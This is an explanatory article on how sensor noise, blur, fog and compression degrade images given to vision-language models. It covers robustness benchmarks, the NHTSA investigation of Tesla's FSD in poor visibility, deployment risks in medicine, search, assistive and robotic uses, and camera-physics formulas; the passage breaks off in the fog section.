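# Vision-language models on degraded images: sensor noise, weather and compression in deployment

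## Vision-language models and degraded images

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text, such as an answer, a description or a transcription. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL are VLMs. Engineers also make robot controllers, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), by training a VLM further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements instead of, or as well as, text.

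Vision-language models often receive poor images in deployment. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, name low-light sensor noise, rain, fog, snow, compression artefacts and blur as common faults, and point out that a high score on curated test images does not guarantee reliable answers on such images. A degradation is any loss of image quality of this kind that arises in ordinary use, without an attacker.

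A single photograph can undergo several degradations before it reaches the model. Suppose a city camera is mounted above a pedestrian crossing. It is dusk and foggy, a man in a dark coat stands at the kerb, and the camera has only a weak mobile connection. The camera sends one frame to a VLM with the question "Is anyone waiting to cross?"

### From the street to the file

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light from the man's coat and scatter lamplight and skylight toward the camera, so he appears only slightly darker than the grey around him. Every later step works with that reduced contrast.

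The lens then focuses the light on the sensor. Missed focus or water on the glass blurs the picture. At dusk the shutter also has to stay open longer, so a passing cyclist smears. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) explains that the lens tube blocks part of the light that arrives at an angle, so even with a clean, well-focused lens, the edges of the sensor receive less light than the centre. If the kerb lies near the edge of the frame, the man is darker still.

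Each pixel on a camera sensor measures how much light fell on it. In low light, random variation between pixels shows up as grain, or noise. The pixels cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of filters. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) describes the usual pattern, in which a quarter of the pixels record red, a quarter blue and half green. The camera estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are therefore estimates, and demosaicing spreads some of the error in a noisy pixel to the pixels around it.

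Demosaicing is one job of the image signal processor, the part of the camera that turns raw sensor readings into a viewable picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives a conventional order: subtract the sensor's built-in offset, demosaic, balance the colours for the lighting, correct them, reduce the brightness range to what a screen can show, and compress the result. Many processors also remove noise, which can erase faint outlines along with the grain. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) notes that a modern processor can have hundreds of proprietary stages, so the city probably cannot find out exactly what its camera did to the frame.

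Compression, typically to JPEG, shrinks the file by discarding detail. On a weak connection the camera may compress images more heavily than usual, and a server along the way may compress them again. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to Claude, warns that lossy compression can introduce artefacts that harm the model's performance, especially after several passes.

### From the file to the answer

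Images can also lose detail after upload, because many services shrink large ones before the model processes them. The uploaded file does not show this loss. Anthropic reduces a 3840×2160 frame to 2576×1449 pixels on its newer models and to 1456×819 on the others, so if the man was 60 pixels tall in the original, he ends up about 40 or 23 pixels tall. OpenAI lets developers choose the setting. For GPT-6 Astra, "original" would keep every pixel of this frame, while "low" fits it within 512×512 pixels, which leaves the man about 8 pixels tall.

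The model then divides the image into patches, small squares of pixels that it treats as units. Claude's patches measure 28×28 pixels, so a man 23 pixels tall can fit inside one. The vision encoder, the model's first main part, turns the patches into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what the image contains at each place.

In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a small network called the merger then combines each block of 2×2 neighbouring vectors into one visual token, the unit that the language model receives (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The encoder's patches are 16×16 pixels, so an image of height *H* and width *W* yields *H* × *W* / (16 × 16 × 4) visual tokens. An image of 896×896 pixels, for example, yields 784 tokens (*VTCBench*, 2025).

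Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, measured 26 models from the Qwen and InternVL families at image sizes from 224 pixels to 8K. As the images grew, the token count rose steeply in the Qwen models but changed little in the InternVL models. Two models given the same file may therefore work from very different amounts of detail.

What remains is to bring image and question together. *LatentLens* (2026) describes the common method. The encoder produces image vectors v₁, …, vₘ. A learned projection (the merger does this job in Qwen3-VL) maps each of them to a vector pᵢ = proj(vᵢ) in the space where the language model represents pieces of text. The words of the question become vectors e₁, …, eₙ in the same space, and the language model receives a single sequence:

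[p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ]

The language model generates the answer from this input, one piece of text at a time. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats this layout of encoder, projector and language model as standard.

That sequence has no entry reserved for image quality. A patch of blank fog produces a vector just as a patch containing a face does, and a badly degraded image produces as many vectors as a sharp one of the same size. Camera files often record exposure time and sensor sensitivity, which would reveal poor light, but Anthropic does not pass this metadata to Claude, and OpenAI reports that its models do not process it. The model therefore has to infer the image's quality from the image itself.

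A VLA shares this chain up to the last step, where it outputs a movement instead of text, so a person may have no sentence to read before the robot acts. Saxena and colleagues argue that robots built on VLMs inherit the underlying model's weaknesses, and that physical settings often make those weaknesses worse.

### Degradations and their imitations

Photographs taken in fog rarely come with a clear photograph of the same scene, which makes it hard to measure what the fog does to a model. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of where damaged image information can still be repaired inside a model, had the same problem with its 543 real low-light photographs. It excluded them from the repair experiment because nobody had photographed the same scenes in good light.

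Researchers mostly test vision-language models on corruptions, which are degradations such as fog, noise or blur that a program adds to a clean image. The scene and question stay the same, so if the answer changes from right to wrong, the corruption is the likely cause. Researchers compare the results with clean accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly on the untouched images. However, results from simulated fog may not apply to real fog, because the simulation may resemble it only loosely.

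*CLEAR* (2026) sorts 16 corruptions by whether they would arise in practice in the environment, at capture, in transmission or in later processing. The frame from the crossing has damage from all four. Most of the tests discussed below apply one corruption at a time, so they do not reproduce this combination.

Severity is the strength setting of a corruption. Tests have between two and eight levels, so "severity 3" can be interpreted only in relation to a particular test. The steps between levels are also uneven. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures five levels of lens blur by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the damaged image with the original and is lower when there is more damage. The ratio falls from 30.5 to 26.4 decibels between the first two levels, but only from 22.3 to 21.5 between the last two. Severity also describes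 how much the image has changed rather than how difficult it is for the model, which may perform poorly on a faint corruption and well on an obvious one.

### ImageNet-C and what a VLM adds

Testing with graded corruptions goes back largely to ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers, an older kind of system that picks one label for a picture from a fixed list. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started with the validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs commonly used to test classifiers, and applied 15 types of corruption at five severities each, producing 75 corrupted versions of the set.

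| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Missed focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, stretched image regions, an enlarged small image, lossy compression |

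The program simulates fog by generating a different random cloud texture for each image and laying it over the picture. Unlike real fog, this overlay does not thicken with distance.

Two decisions by Hendrycks and Dietterich shaped later work. They measured average performance over the corruptions, while most robustness research at the time dealt with adversarial attacks and therefore the worst case. They also asked researchers not to train on the corruptions, because people cope with distortions they have never seen and they wanted the benchmark to test whether networks could too. In the early results, error on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet, an early deep network, to 23.9% for the later ResNet-50, but the additional error from corruptions hardly changed.

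Researchers applied the method to VLMs with few changes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, applied 29 image corruptions at a light and a heavy setting. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) took its noise, blur, snow and fog from an existing software library. Saxena and colleagues extended the list to 49 image changes, including watermarks and resizing faults.

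A classifier has only the image to work from, so its measured accuracy falls when the image is badly degraded. A VLM also has the question and a language model with a great deal of general knowledge. Qwen3-VL, for instance, starts from language models that Alibaba had already trained, and the first stage of its training changes only the merger, not the language model. The answer a model would give from the text and its general knowledge alone is its language prior. If a model is asked whether anyone is waiting at a crossing and can make out nothing in the fog, it may still answer "Yes, one person is waiting at the kerb", because people do wait at crossings. If someone is there, the answer happens to be right, but the model could give the same answer about an empty kerb, and a reader could not tell the two cases apart from the answer alone.

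Researchers can measure how much a language prior can contribute by asking the questions without the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten options each, Saxena and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3-VL model they tested answered 31.5% correctly with the image and 24.4% without it, where blind guessing would give 10%. A corruption that wiped out the image entirely might therefore lower the model's score by only about seven points, and someone who saw only that small drop could mistake the model for a robust one. On MMBench, whose questions depend more on the image, the same model fell from 88.4% to about 40% when the image was removed.

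Free-text answers raise a further difficulty because a VLM can decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues scored models by how well their captions for corrupted images still matched the original images. MiniGPT v2 came last, with 442 points out of a possible 2,900, while the leader scored 857. They attributed its low score to its tendency not to caption corrupted images. Declining may well be the right response at the foggy crossing, but this scoring method counts it as a failure.

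## Uses in which a degraded image can cause harm

The harm from a wrong answer about a foggy crossing depends on how the city uses that answer. Missing one pedestrian barely changes a monthly count, but if the city uses the answer to decide how long to hold traffic, the same mistake can leave that person in the road when the cars start to move. The model and the image are the same in both cases, so a test score alone is not enough to judge whether the model is fit for a particular use.

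### Five questions about a use

A deployer can ask five questions about each task it gives the model, with the degradations in mind that the site actually produces.

1. How bad is the worst plausible wrong answer? Errors in both directions count. Missing the man at the kerb may injure him, while reporting a man who isn't there only delays some drivers.
2. How much time is there to correct it? The clock starts when the image degrades and stops when nobody can prevent the harm any more.
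3. Would a person notice? Somebody has to be able to check the answer against the scene or another source, and also needs a reason to check. A fluent, confident answer gives them none.
4. Would many units fail together? A dirty lens affects one camera, but fog affects every camera in the valley, and a new compression setting can affect a whole fleet on a clear day.
5. Is there a fallback, and does it still work in the conditions that spoiled the image? A second camera on the same pole is in the same fog.

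Image degradation is usually a question of quality if the worst answer would cause only financial loss or inconvenience that someone can later put right. If the answer could injure someone, degradation is a safety matter unless somebody or something notices the problem, enough time remains to respond, and there is a safe alternative to acting on the answer. For example, a warning half a second before a collision comes too late for even the most attentive driver, and a passenger with no brake pedal cannot brake even if warned early.

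A safeguard that seems adequate for one unit can fail when many units degrade at once. Suppose one operator monitors 200 crossings and takes over whenever a camera's image becomes unreliable. The operator can handle cameras that fail one at a time, but if evening fog degrades all 200 together, most of the crossings have no working fallback.

### Driving in glare, fog and dust

The best-documented case is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) investigation, under way since October 2024, of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that drives the car while a human supervises. The case is relevant because a vision-language model (VLM) might be deployed in the same kind of setting, where software acts on camera images in bad visibility and a person is supposed to step in when it fails. NHTSA does not describe FSD as a VLM, so the case is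 not evidence of how accurate VLMs are.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The pedestrian died in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Krisher's *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031), the first stage of its investigation, on 17 October 2024.

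On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes by then, one of them fatal, and six more incidents still to be examined. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they malfunctioned.

In 2024 the alleged fault was that the car did not react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 the agency's main concern was that the degradation detection system allegedly does not detect when the cameras' view has become too poor or warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced this software when it began to drop radar in mid-2021.

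#### How much time the driver has

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either did not detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A short calculation shows how little time fog can leave. Let *d* be the distance at which a stopped car first becomes visible, *v* the speed of the approaching car and *a* its deceleration under braking. The time left for the software to notice the problem, for the alert to appear and for the driver to react is

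*t* = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

If an obstacle emerges from fog 80 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 6 m/s², the driver has about 1.1 seconds to start braking at 90 km/h (25 m/s) and still stop in time, or about 4.1 seconds at 54 km/h (15 m/s). These values are illustrative, not measurements from the crashes, but they show why an alert cannot wait until the software has failed to find the obstacle. At the higher speed, the driver needs the warning when the fog begins, or the car has to slow down by itself.

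In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July containing 24 requests, NHTSA asks Tesla how long its system takes to recognise an obscured stretch of road after it comes into view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. A deployer of any camera-based system could ask its supplier for the same three figures, because a statement that the system warns the operator gives little assurance without them.

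#### Whether the driver would notice

Drivers can usually see fog, but it is harder for them to tell when the software can no longer handle the conditions. This is especially true in glare, where a driver who lowers the sun visor may see the road well enough while the camera image is washed out. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to avert the hazard themselves.

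Tesla also made the warning less conspicuous in 2024, changing its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the chime. The agency wants to know why, and how the change affected safety. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off in every harmless haze. The agency separately asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. Each such adjustment risks missing some real cases, so the agency's letter covers both kinds of error.

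Drivers' expectations also affect safety. The agency lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including claims that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when the road is no longer visible.

Tesla treats the driver as the safeguard at all times. The owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* states that the system does not make the car autonomous and requires a fully attentive driver who is ready to act immediately. It also warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. On this view, the alert is an aid, and drivers must keep watching the road even when no alert appears.

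That assigns responsibility clearly, but it does not give the driver more time, and it assumes a degree of attention that people find hard to maintain. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes automation complacency, the tendency to become less vigilant when a machine handles routine work smoothly. A camera in the cabin checks whether the driver is watching, but according to Tesla's manual this monitoring does not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Drivers are likely to wear sunglasses in the same low sun that dazzles the outside cameras, so low sun can weaken the car's view of the road and its check on the driver at the same time.

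#### Whether another sensor would help

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar, which would make it a different kind of fallback. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports messages in which Musk defended Tesla's removal of radar. He argued that cameras are now so good that ordinary radar adds more noise than information, so a car with cameras alone is safer. He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said none existed when Tesla made the decision. Electrek replies that such radar has been widely available for years.

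Musk's argument has some merit. When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose between them, and if it often chooses the wrong one, the second sensor makes things worse. But an average over all driving can't show whether a fallback is useful, because the fallback is needed only in the small share of driving where the main sensor fails. The relevant comparison is between cameras alone and cameras with radar in fog, dust and glare. NHTSA has requested some of the information needed for this comparison, including the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight.

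Tesla may already have made such a comparison. It gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that the document contains an analysis in radar's favour, but this is a guess because the contents are not public. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that its answers would show competitors how FSD works and how Tesla assesses its effectiveness. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that a later answer has no public version.

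#### How much the case proves

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require the number of miles driven with FSD in fog, glare and dust. Judging whether that rate is high would require a comparison with people driving themselves in the same conditions. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. So far, NHTSA has raised concerns but has not determined that FSD has a defect.

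The evidence on the safeguard, Tesla's degradation detection system, is stronger than the evidence on the rate. Tesla began to develop an update to the system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla's own later analysis found that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than preventing them. It identified no such effect for the other six. A software update can quickly bring a good fix to millions of cars, but any blind spot it leaves remains in all of them. Tesla has since announced direct photon counting, a way of processing the camera signal that it presents as a remedy for glare. Even if it works, glare is only one of the three conditions in these crashes.

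As of October 2026, there is no known recall from this investigation, and a Digital Trends timeline that runs into October lists none. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and the details of the crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). An engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months and ends with the agency closing the case or pressing for a recall (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*), so this one could run until September 2027.

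On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opens an audit of how Tesla certified the vehicle, notes that it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The audit does not concern visibility. But a passenger in a Cybercab cannot take over in fog, however early the warning comes, so the car itself has to slow down, stop somewhere safe or get help.

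### Medicine, aerial images, assistance and documents

A deployer can ask the five questions about other uses and answer them by looking at how the work is organised. The answers show where a failure would go uncorrected, but finding out how often a model fails requires testing it on images from that use.

A hospital might use a VLM to draft reports on chest X-rays. A low radiation dose makes the image noisier, and a patient who moves blurs it. Either can hide a fine detail such as the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung. If a radiologist examines every image before signing the report, they usually have time to catch the model's mistakes, and the hospital can repeat the X-ray. These safeguards are weaker if the hospital uses the model to decide which images the radiologist reads first, because a patient whose collapsed lung the model missed goes to the back of the queue and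 may be harmed by the delay before anyone looks at the image.

A badly adjusted X-ray machine degrades the images of every patient it scans, and a change to the compression settings of a hospital's image archive can affect every department. The model's language prior adds to the danger because many chest X-rays show nothing urgent, so a model that can make out little in an image may write an ordinary, reassuring report.

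In aerial images, the object that matters may occupy very few pixels. Suppose a rescue team searches a hillside with a drone whose video frame is 3840 pixels wide and covers 192 metres of ground. Each pixel then covers 5 centimetres, so a person 1.7 metres tall lying on the ground is 34 pixels long. If the team sends the frame to Claude, resizing leaves the whole person smaller than one patch. Haze or vibration also reduces the contrast in what remains.

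In a drone search for a missing person, a false alarm sends the team on an unnecessary walk, but a miss may lead to a death. The team is also unlikely to notice a miss, because once the model has reported a sector empty, the searchers move on and have little reason to return. The drone can fly lower or come back when the haze lifts, but only if someone knows that the first pass was unreliable. Several drones over the same hillside do not provide independent checks, since they all fly through the same haze. Errors are usually much less harmful in a land-use map made from satellite images. Cloud may hide the same fields from every camera on a satellite, but the analyst can often wait for a clear day, and an error in the map seldom hurts anyone before somebody corrects it. An emergency service that uses satellite images to choose an evacuation route during a flood cannot wait, and the cloud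 that brought the flood may still be there.

Errors are hardest to notice when a model assists blind people. Someone who photographs a medicine box to ask what it contains cannot see whether the label is sharp, well lit or even in the frame, and cannot check the answer against the picture. If the model reads a blurred "50 mg" as "5 mg", the person taking the tablets may therefore rely on the wrong strength. A refusal is much more useful here than a guess. A message such as "The label is blurred, please hold the phone further away" delays the user by a few seconds, and a pharmacist or a sighted friend can help if the next attempt also fails.

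At a road crossing, the same person has no time to take a second photograph. A false report that the light is green can lead them into traffic, and if the model declines to answer, they are safe only if they wait for another signal, such as an audible one. An app provider might therefore approve a model for reading post but not for crossing roads, even on the same phone.

When a model reads a document, the harm depends on which character it gets wrong. Heavy compression or a faint scan can erase a decimal point, so that the model reads 2.5 as 25. This is a nuisance in the description of a holiday flat, but on a prescription it makes the dose ten times too high. People are less likely to notice such mistakes than garbled text, because 25 is a valid number.

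Documents offer checks that most photographs lack. The lines of an invoice have to add up to its total, and an international bank account number contains two check digits, which a program can use to catch most misreadings. Both checks still work on a bad scan. Where no such check exists, as with a handwritten dose, someone has to compare the reading with the original or ask the sender. There is usually time for this, but an office that processes 10,000 pages overnight may act on the results before anyone has looked at them, and dirt on the scanner glass would affect every page.

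### Robots and repeated steps

A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model makes many decisions in a row, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
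| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If image degradation lowers a robot's success rate on each step from 99.9% to 99%, its success rate on 100-step jobs falls from 90% to 37%. A test of single steps would show only the first drop, which looks negligible.

However, errors at successive steps are unlikely to be independent in fog, because fog that hides the edge of a pallet at one step will probably hide it at the next. A robot that moves pallets across a yard might do one job in ten on a foggy morning, with each step succeeding 99.9% of the time in clear air and 90.9% of the time in fog. Its average success rate per step would still be 99%, but it would complete 90% of its jobs in clear weather and fewer than one in 10,000 in fog, or about 81% overall.

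So the independent formula underestimates the total number of successful jobs here and greatly overestimates how many succeed on foggy mornings. A manager who knew only the 99% average would expect about 37% of jobs to succeed on any day and would not foresee a morning when practically none did. The consequences are worse with several robots. If 100 robots each had an independent 37% chance of success, the chance that all would fail on the same morning would be practically zero, but in the fog of this example it is over 99%. Even this calculation treats the steps within one foggy job as independent, which they hardly are when the same pallet stays hidden.

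Retrying a failed step also helps less when the degradation persists. If failures were independent, one retry would reduce a step's failure rate from 1% to 0.01% and raise the success rate of a 100-step job from 37% to 99%. In fog, the second attempt starts from nearly the same image as the first, so it is likely to fail for the same reason. Changing the image helps more, for instance by moving closer, switching on a lamp at a low angle, or stopping until the fog clears. Stopping is a good fallback for a robot that moves pallets but less so for one holding a load above someone's head, so the deployer has to decide in advance what a safe stop is at each stage of the job.

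## Noise, blur and weather in the camera image

Before installing a camera, a deployer can estimate how badly its images will degrade, using a few facts from its data sheet and a few about the site, such as how dark it gets, how fast things move past and how thick the fog becomes. The examples here again use the camera at the pedestrian crossing, with an assumed 90-degree view across its 3840-pixel-wide frame. They cover only what happens before the camera compresses the image.

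### Noise

During an exposure, photons (particles of light) strike each pixel of the sensor and release electrons. The camera's electronics convert their charge into a voltage and then into a number. Standard 1288 (EMVA, 2021), the European Machine Vision Association's rules for measuring cameras, models these steps. Even if nothing in the scene changes, the number varies from one exposure to the next.

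Part of this variation, photon shot noise, comes from the light itself. Photons arrive at random, like raindrops on a paving slab, so two equal exposures of the same wall seldom collect exactly the same number. If a pixel collects *N* electrons on average, the count typically varies by √*N*, and no camera can avoid this. Read noise comes from the electronics that measure the charge. Its size, *r* electrons, stays the same however much light arrives. The two errors are independent, so their squares add up, and the signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel is

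SNR = *N* / √(*N* + *r*²)

In a camera with a read noise of 3 electrons, a pixel that collects 1,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000/√1,009, or about 31, so its brightness is uncertain by about 3%. A pixel that collects 10 electrons has a ratio of 10/√19, or about 2.3, so its brightness is uncertain by about 44%. At 3.5 electrons, the noise is as large as the signal. The formula leaves out the rounding of the voltage to whole numbers, which usually matters little, and electrons released by heat, which matter in long exposures and hot camera housings.

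To use the formula, the deployer needs *N* for the darkest object that matters. Suppose a pixel is full at 10,000 electrons and the camera multiplies its signal by 16 at dusk. White objects then reach full brightness with only 625 electrons. A dark coat that reflects a twentieth as much light gives about 31 electrons and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5. The multiplication brightens the picture but hardly improves the ratio, because it amplifies the noise too.

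The two-part formula is too simple for very low light. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, add rounding error and row noise, which is an error shared by all pixels in a row and appears as horizontal stripes. They measured read noise by taking pictures in a dark room with the lens cap on, and found that a few pixels had much larger errors than the usual bell curve predicts.

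One experiment tested whether these details matter by training denoising networks on simulated noise and trying them on real photographs from a Sony camera. In the darkest of three settings, the network trained on plain bell-curve noise reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.0 decibels. The network trained with the full noise model reached 36.3 decibels, which cuts the squared error by about 70% and matches a network trained on real noisy photographs. The experiment tested denoisers, not VLMs, but it shows that a network's performance can depend heavily on how closely the simulated noise in its training data resembles real noise.

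### How the camera changes its own noise

In raw sensor data, the shot noise in one pixel is unrelated to the shot noise in the next. A VLM normally receives a processed picture, in which demosaicing has spread part of each pixel's error to its neighbours. Park, Oh and Cho (2026), in *TM-BSN*, show that the errors in processed photographs are correlated within a diamond-shaped area around each pixel. The grain therefore forms small clumps instead of single specks.

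Other steps also change the noise. Colour balancing increases it by multiplying the colour channels by constants greater than one, according to *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021). *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) finds that tone mapping, which fits the brightness range to a screen, changes the noise most drastically. Tone mapping cuts off values that are too dark or too bright, so the remaining errors may no longer average out to zero. In a nearly black area, for example, cutting off the negative errors leaves the positive ones, which turn the area slightly grey.

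Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel largely averages out, but clumped noise averages out less. Averaging the 784 pixels in one of Claude's patches would reduce independent noise by a factor of √784, or 28. If the noise came in clumps of nine pixels that all had the same error, the patch would hold only about 87 independent values, and averaging would reduce the noise by a factor of about 9. A vision encoder does more than average pixels, so these factors don't predict a model's accuracy, but two images with equally strong noise can clearly differ in how much detail is recoverable.

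Most tests add independent noise to the processed image. Saxena and colleagues use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2%, 6% or 10% of the full brightness range. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, simulate darkness by dimming the image, then adding shot noise and sensor noise. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) concludes that independent noise is realistic enough for raw data but not for processed images.

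*ELVIS* (2025), which simulates low-light video, leaves out the correlated faults because they differ with each camera's image processor. The amount of clumping also varies with the demosaicing method. *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) reports that with more sophisticated demosaicing, the noise in brightness becomes nearly independent again, while the noise in colour stays strongly clumped and looks like coloured blotches.

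A deployer can measure a camera's noise by photographing a still scene twice with the same settings and subtracting one image from the other. The scene cancels out, and the standard deviation of the difference, divided by √2, is the noise level. EMVA also uses pairs of images, but only raw ones, because demosaicing, denoising and sharpening break the assumptions behind its calculations. A pair of processed images still shows how strong the remaining noise is and whether it forms clumps, but not how many electrons the pixels collected.

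### Motion blur and defocus

An object that moves while the shutter is open leaves a smear. To calculate the length of the smear in pixels, express the focal length in pixels as well:

*F* = *W* / (2 tan(*θ*/2))

where *W* is the width of the frame in pixels and *θ* the angle it takes in. For the camera at the crossing, *F* is 3840/(2 tan 45°) = 1920. Near the middle of the frame, an object *s* metres wide at a distance of *Z* metres covers about *F* · *s*/*Z* pixels. If it crosses the view at speed *v* during an exposure of *T* seconds, it travels *v* · *T* metres, so the blur is

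*b* = *F* · *v* · *T* / *Z*

A cyclist riding past at 5 m/s, 10 metres from the camera, leaves a 32-pixel smear in a 1/30-second exposure. At 1/500 of a second the smear is only about 2 pixels, but the sensor collects less light. A pixel that collected 1,000 electrons now collects 60, and its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 31 to about 7. Wei and colleagues point out that a wider lens opening collects more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus, and that a flash only helps with nearby objects.

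The distance an object travels during the exposure also shows which details the blur will hide, whatever the resolution. At 1/30 of a second the cyclist travels 17 centimetres, which leaves the cyclist recognisable but makes the lettering on a jacket unreadable.

The motion of a camera on a vehicle or drone also blurs the image. If the camera turns at *ω* radians per second, everything near the middle of the frame smears by about *F* · *ω* · *T* pixels, regardless of distance. A drone with the same lens that turns at 20 degrees per second blurs its picture by about 7 pixels at an exposure of 1/100 of a second. When a car drives forward, objects smear outward from the point it is heading for. At 25 m/s and the same exposure, a road sign 20 metres ahead and 800 pixels from that point smears by 800 × 25 × 0.01/20, or 10 pixels.

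Defocus has a different cause. A lens focuses sharply at one distance, and a point nearer or farther away spreads into a disc. With a lens opening *D* metres wide and the focus at *Z*₀ metres, the disc measures about

*c* = *F* · *D* · |1/*Z* − 1/*Z*₀|

pixels across. If the opening is 2 millimetres wide and the focus is at 10 metres, an object at 50 metres spreads by only 0.3 pixels, but one 30 centimetres away spreads by about 12. A small outdoor camera therefore rarely has trouble with defocus unless someone sets the focus wrongly or something comes very close. Phones held up to a label have this trouble much more often.

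The defocus formula includes neither speed nor exposure time, so a faster shutter does not reduce defocus. Defocus softens detail in every direction, even in a still scene, whereas motion blur stretches detail in one direction and, with a fixed camera, affects only what moves.

Tests simplify both motion blur and defocus. Saxena and colleagues blur the whole picture evenly, with motion smears of 5, 9 or 15 pixels and defocus discs with a radius of 1, 3 or 5 pixels. At the crossing, a slow shutter would smear the cyclist but leave the kerb sharp. Blur sizes in pixels are also comparable only as a share of the image width. The cyclist's 32-pixel smear is 0.8% of the width of a 3840-pixel frame, whereas a 15-pixel smear is 2.3% of the width of a 640-pixel picture.

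The order of steps in simulating blur also matters, because real blur happens to the light before the sensor adds noise and before bright areas reach their maximum value. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) follows this order. It converts a raw image to values proportional to the light, blurs it, converts it back to raw form to add noise, and then applies the full processing that produces an ordinary picture. If a street lamp is 50 times as bright as the brightest value the camera can record, and defocus spreads its light evenly over 25 pixels, each pixel still receives twice the maximum, so the lamp appears as a large white disc. Blurring the finished picture instead spreads a lamp already limited to the maximum value into a faint grey smudge.

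### Fog

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own. The standard haze model describes both effects:

*I* = *J* · *t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

Here *J* is the object's brightness in clear air and *I* is the brightness that reaches the camera. The airlight *A* is the brightness of fog so thick that nothing shows through. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera from *d* metres away, and *β* measures how dense the fog is.

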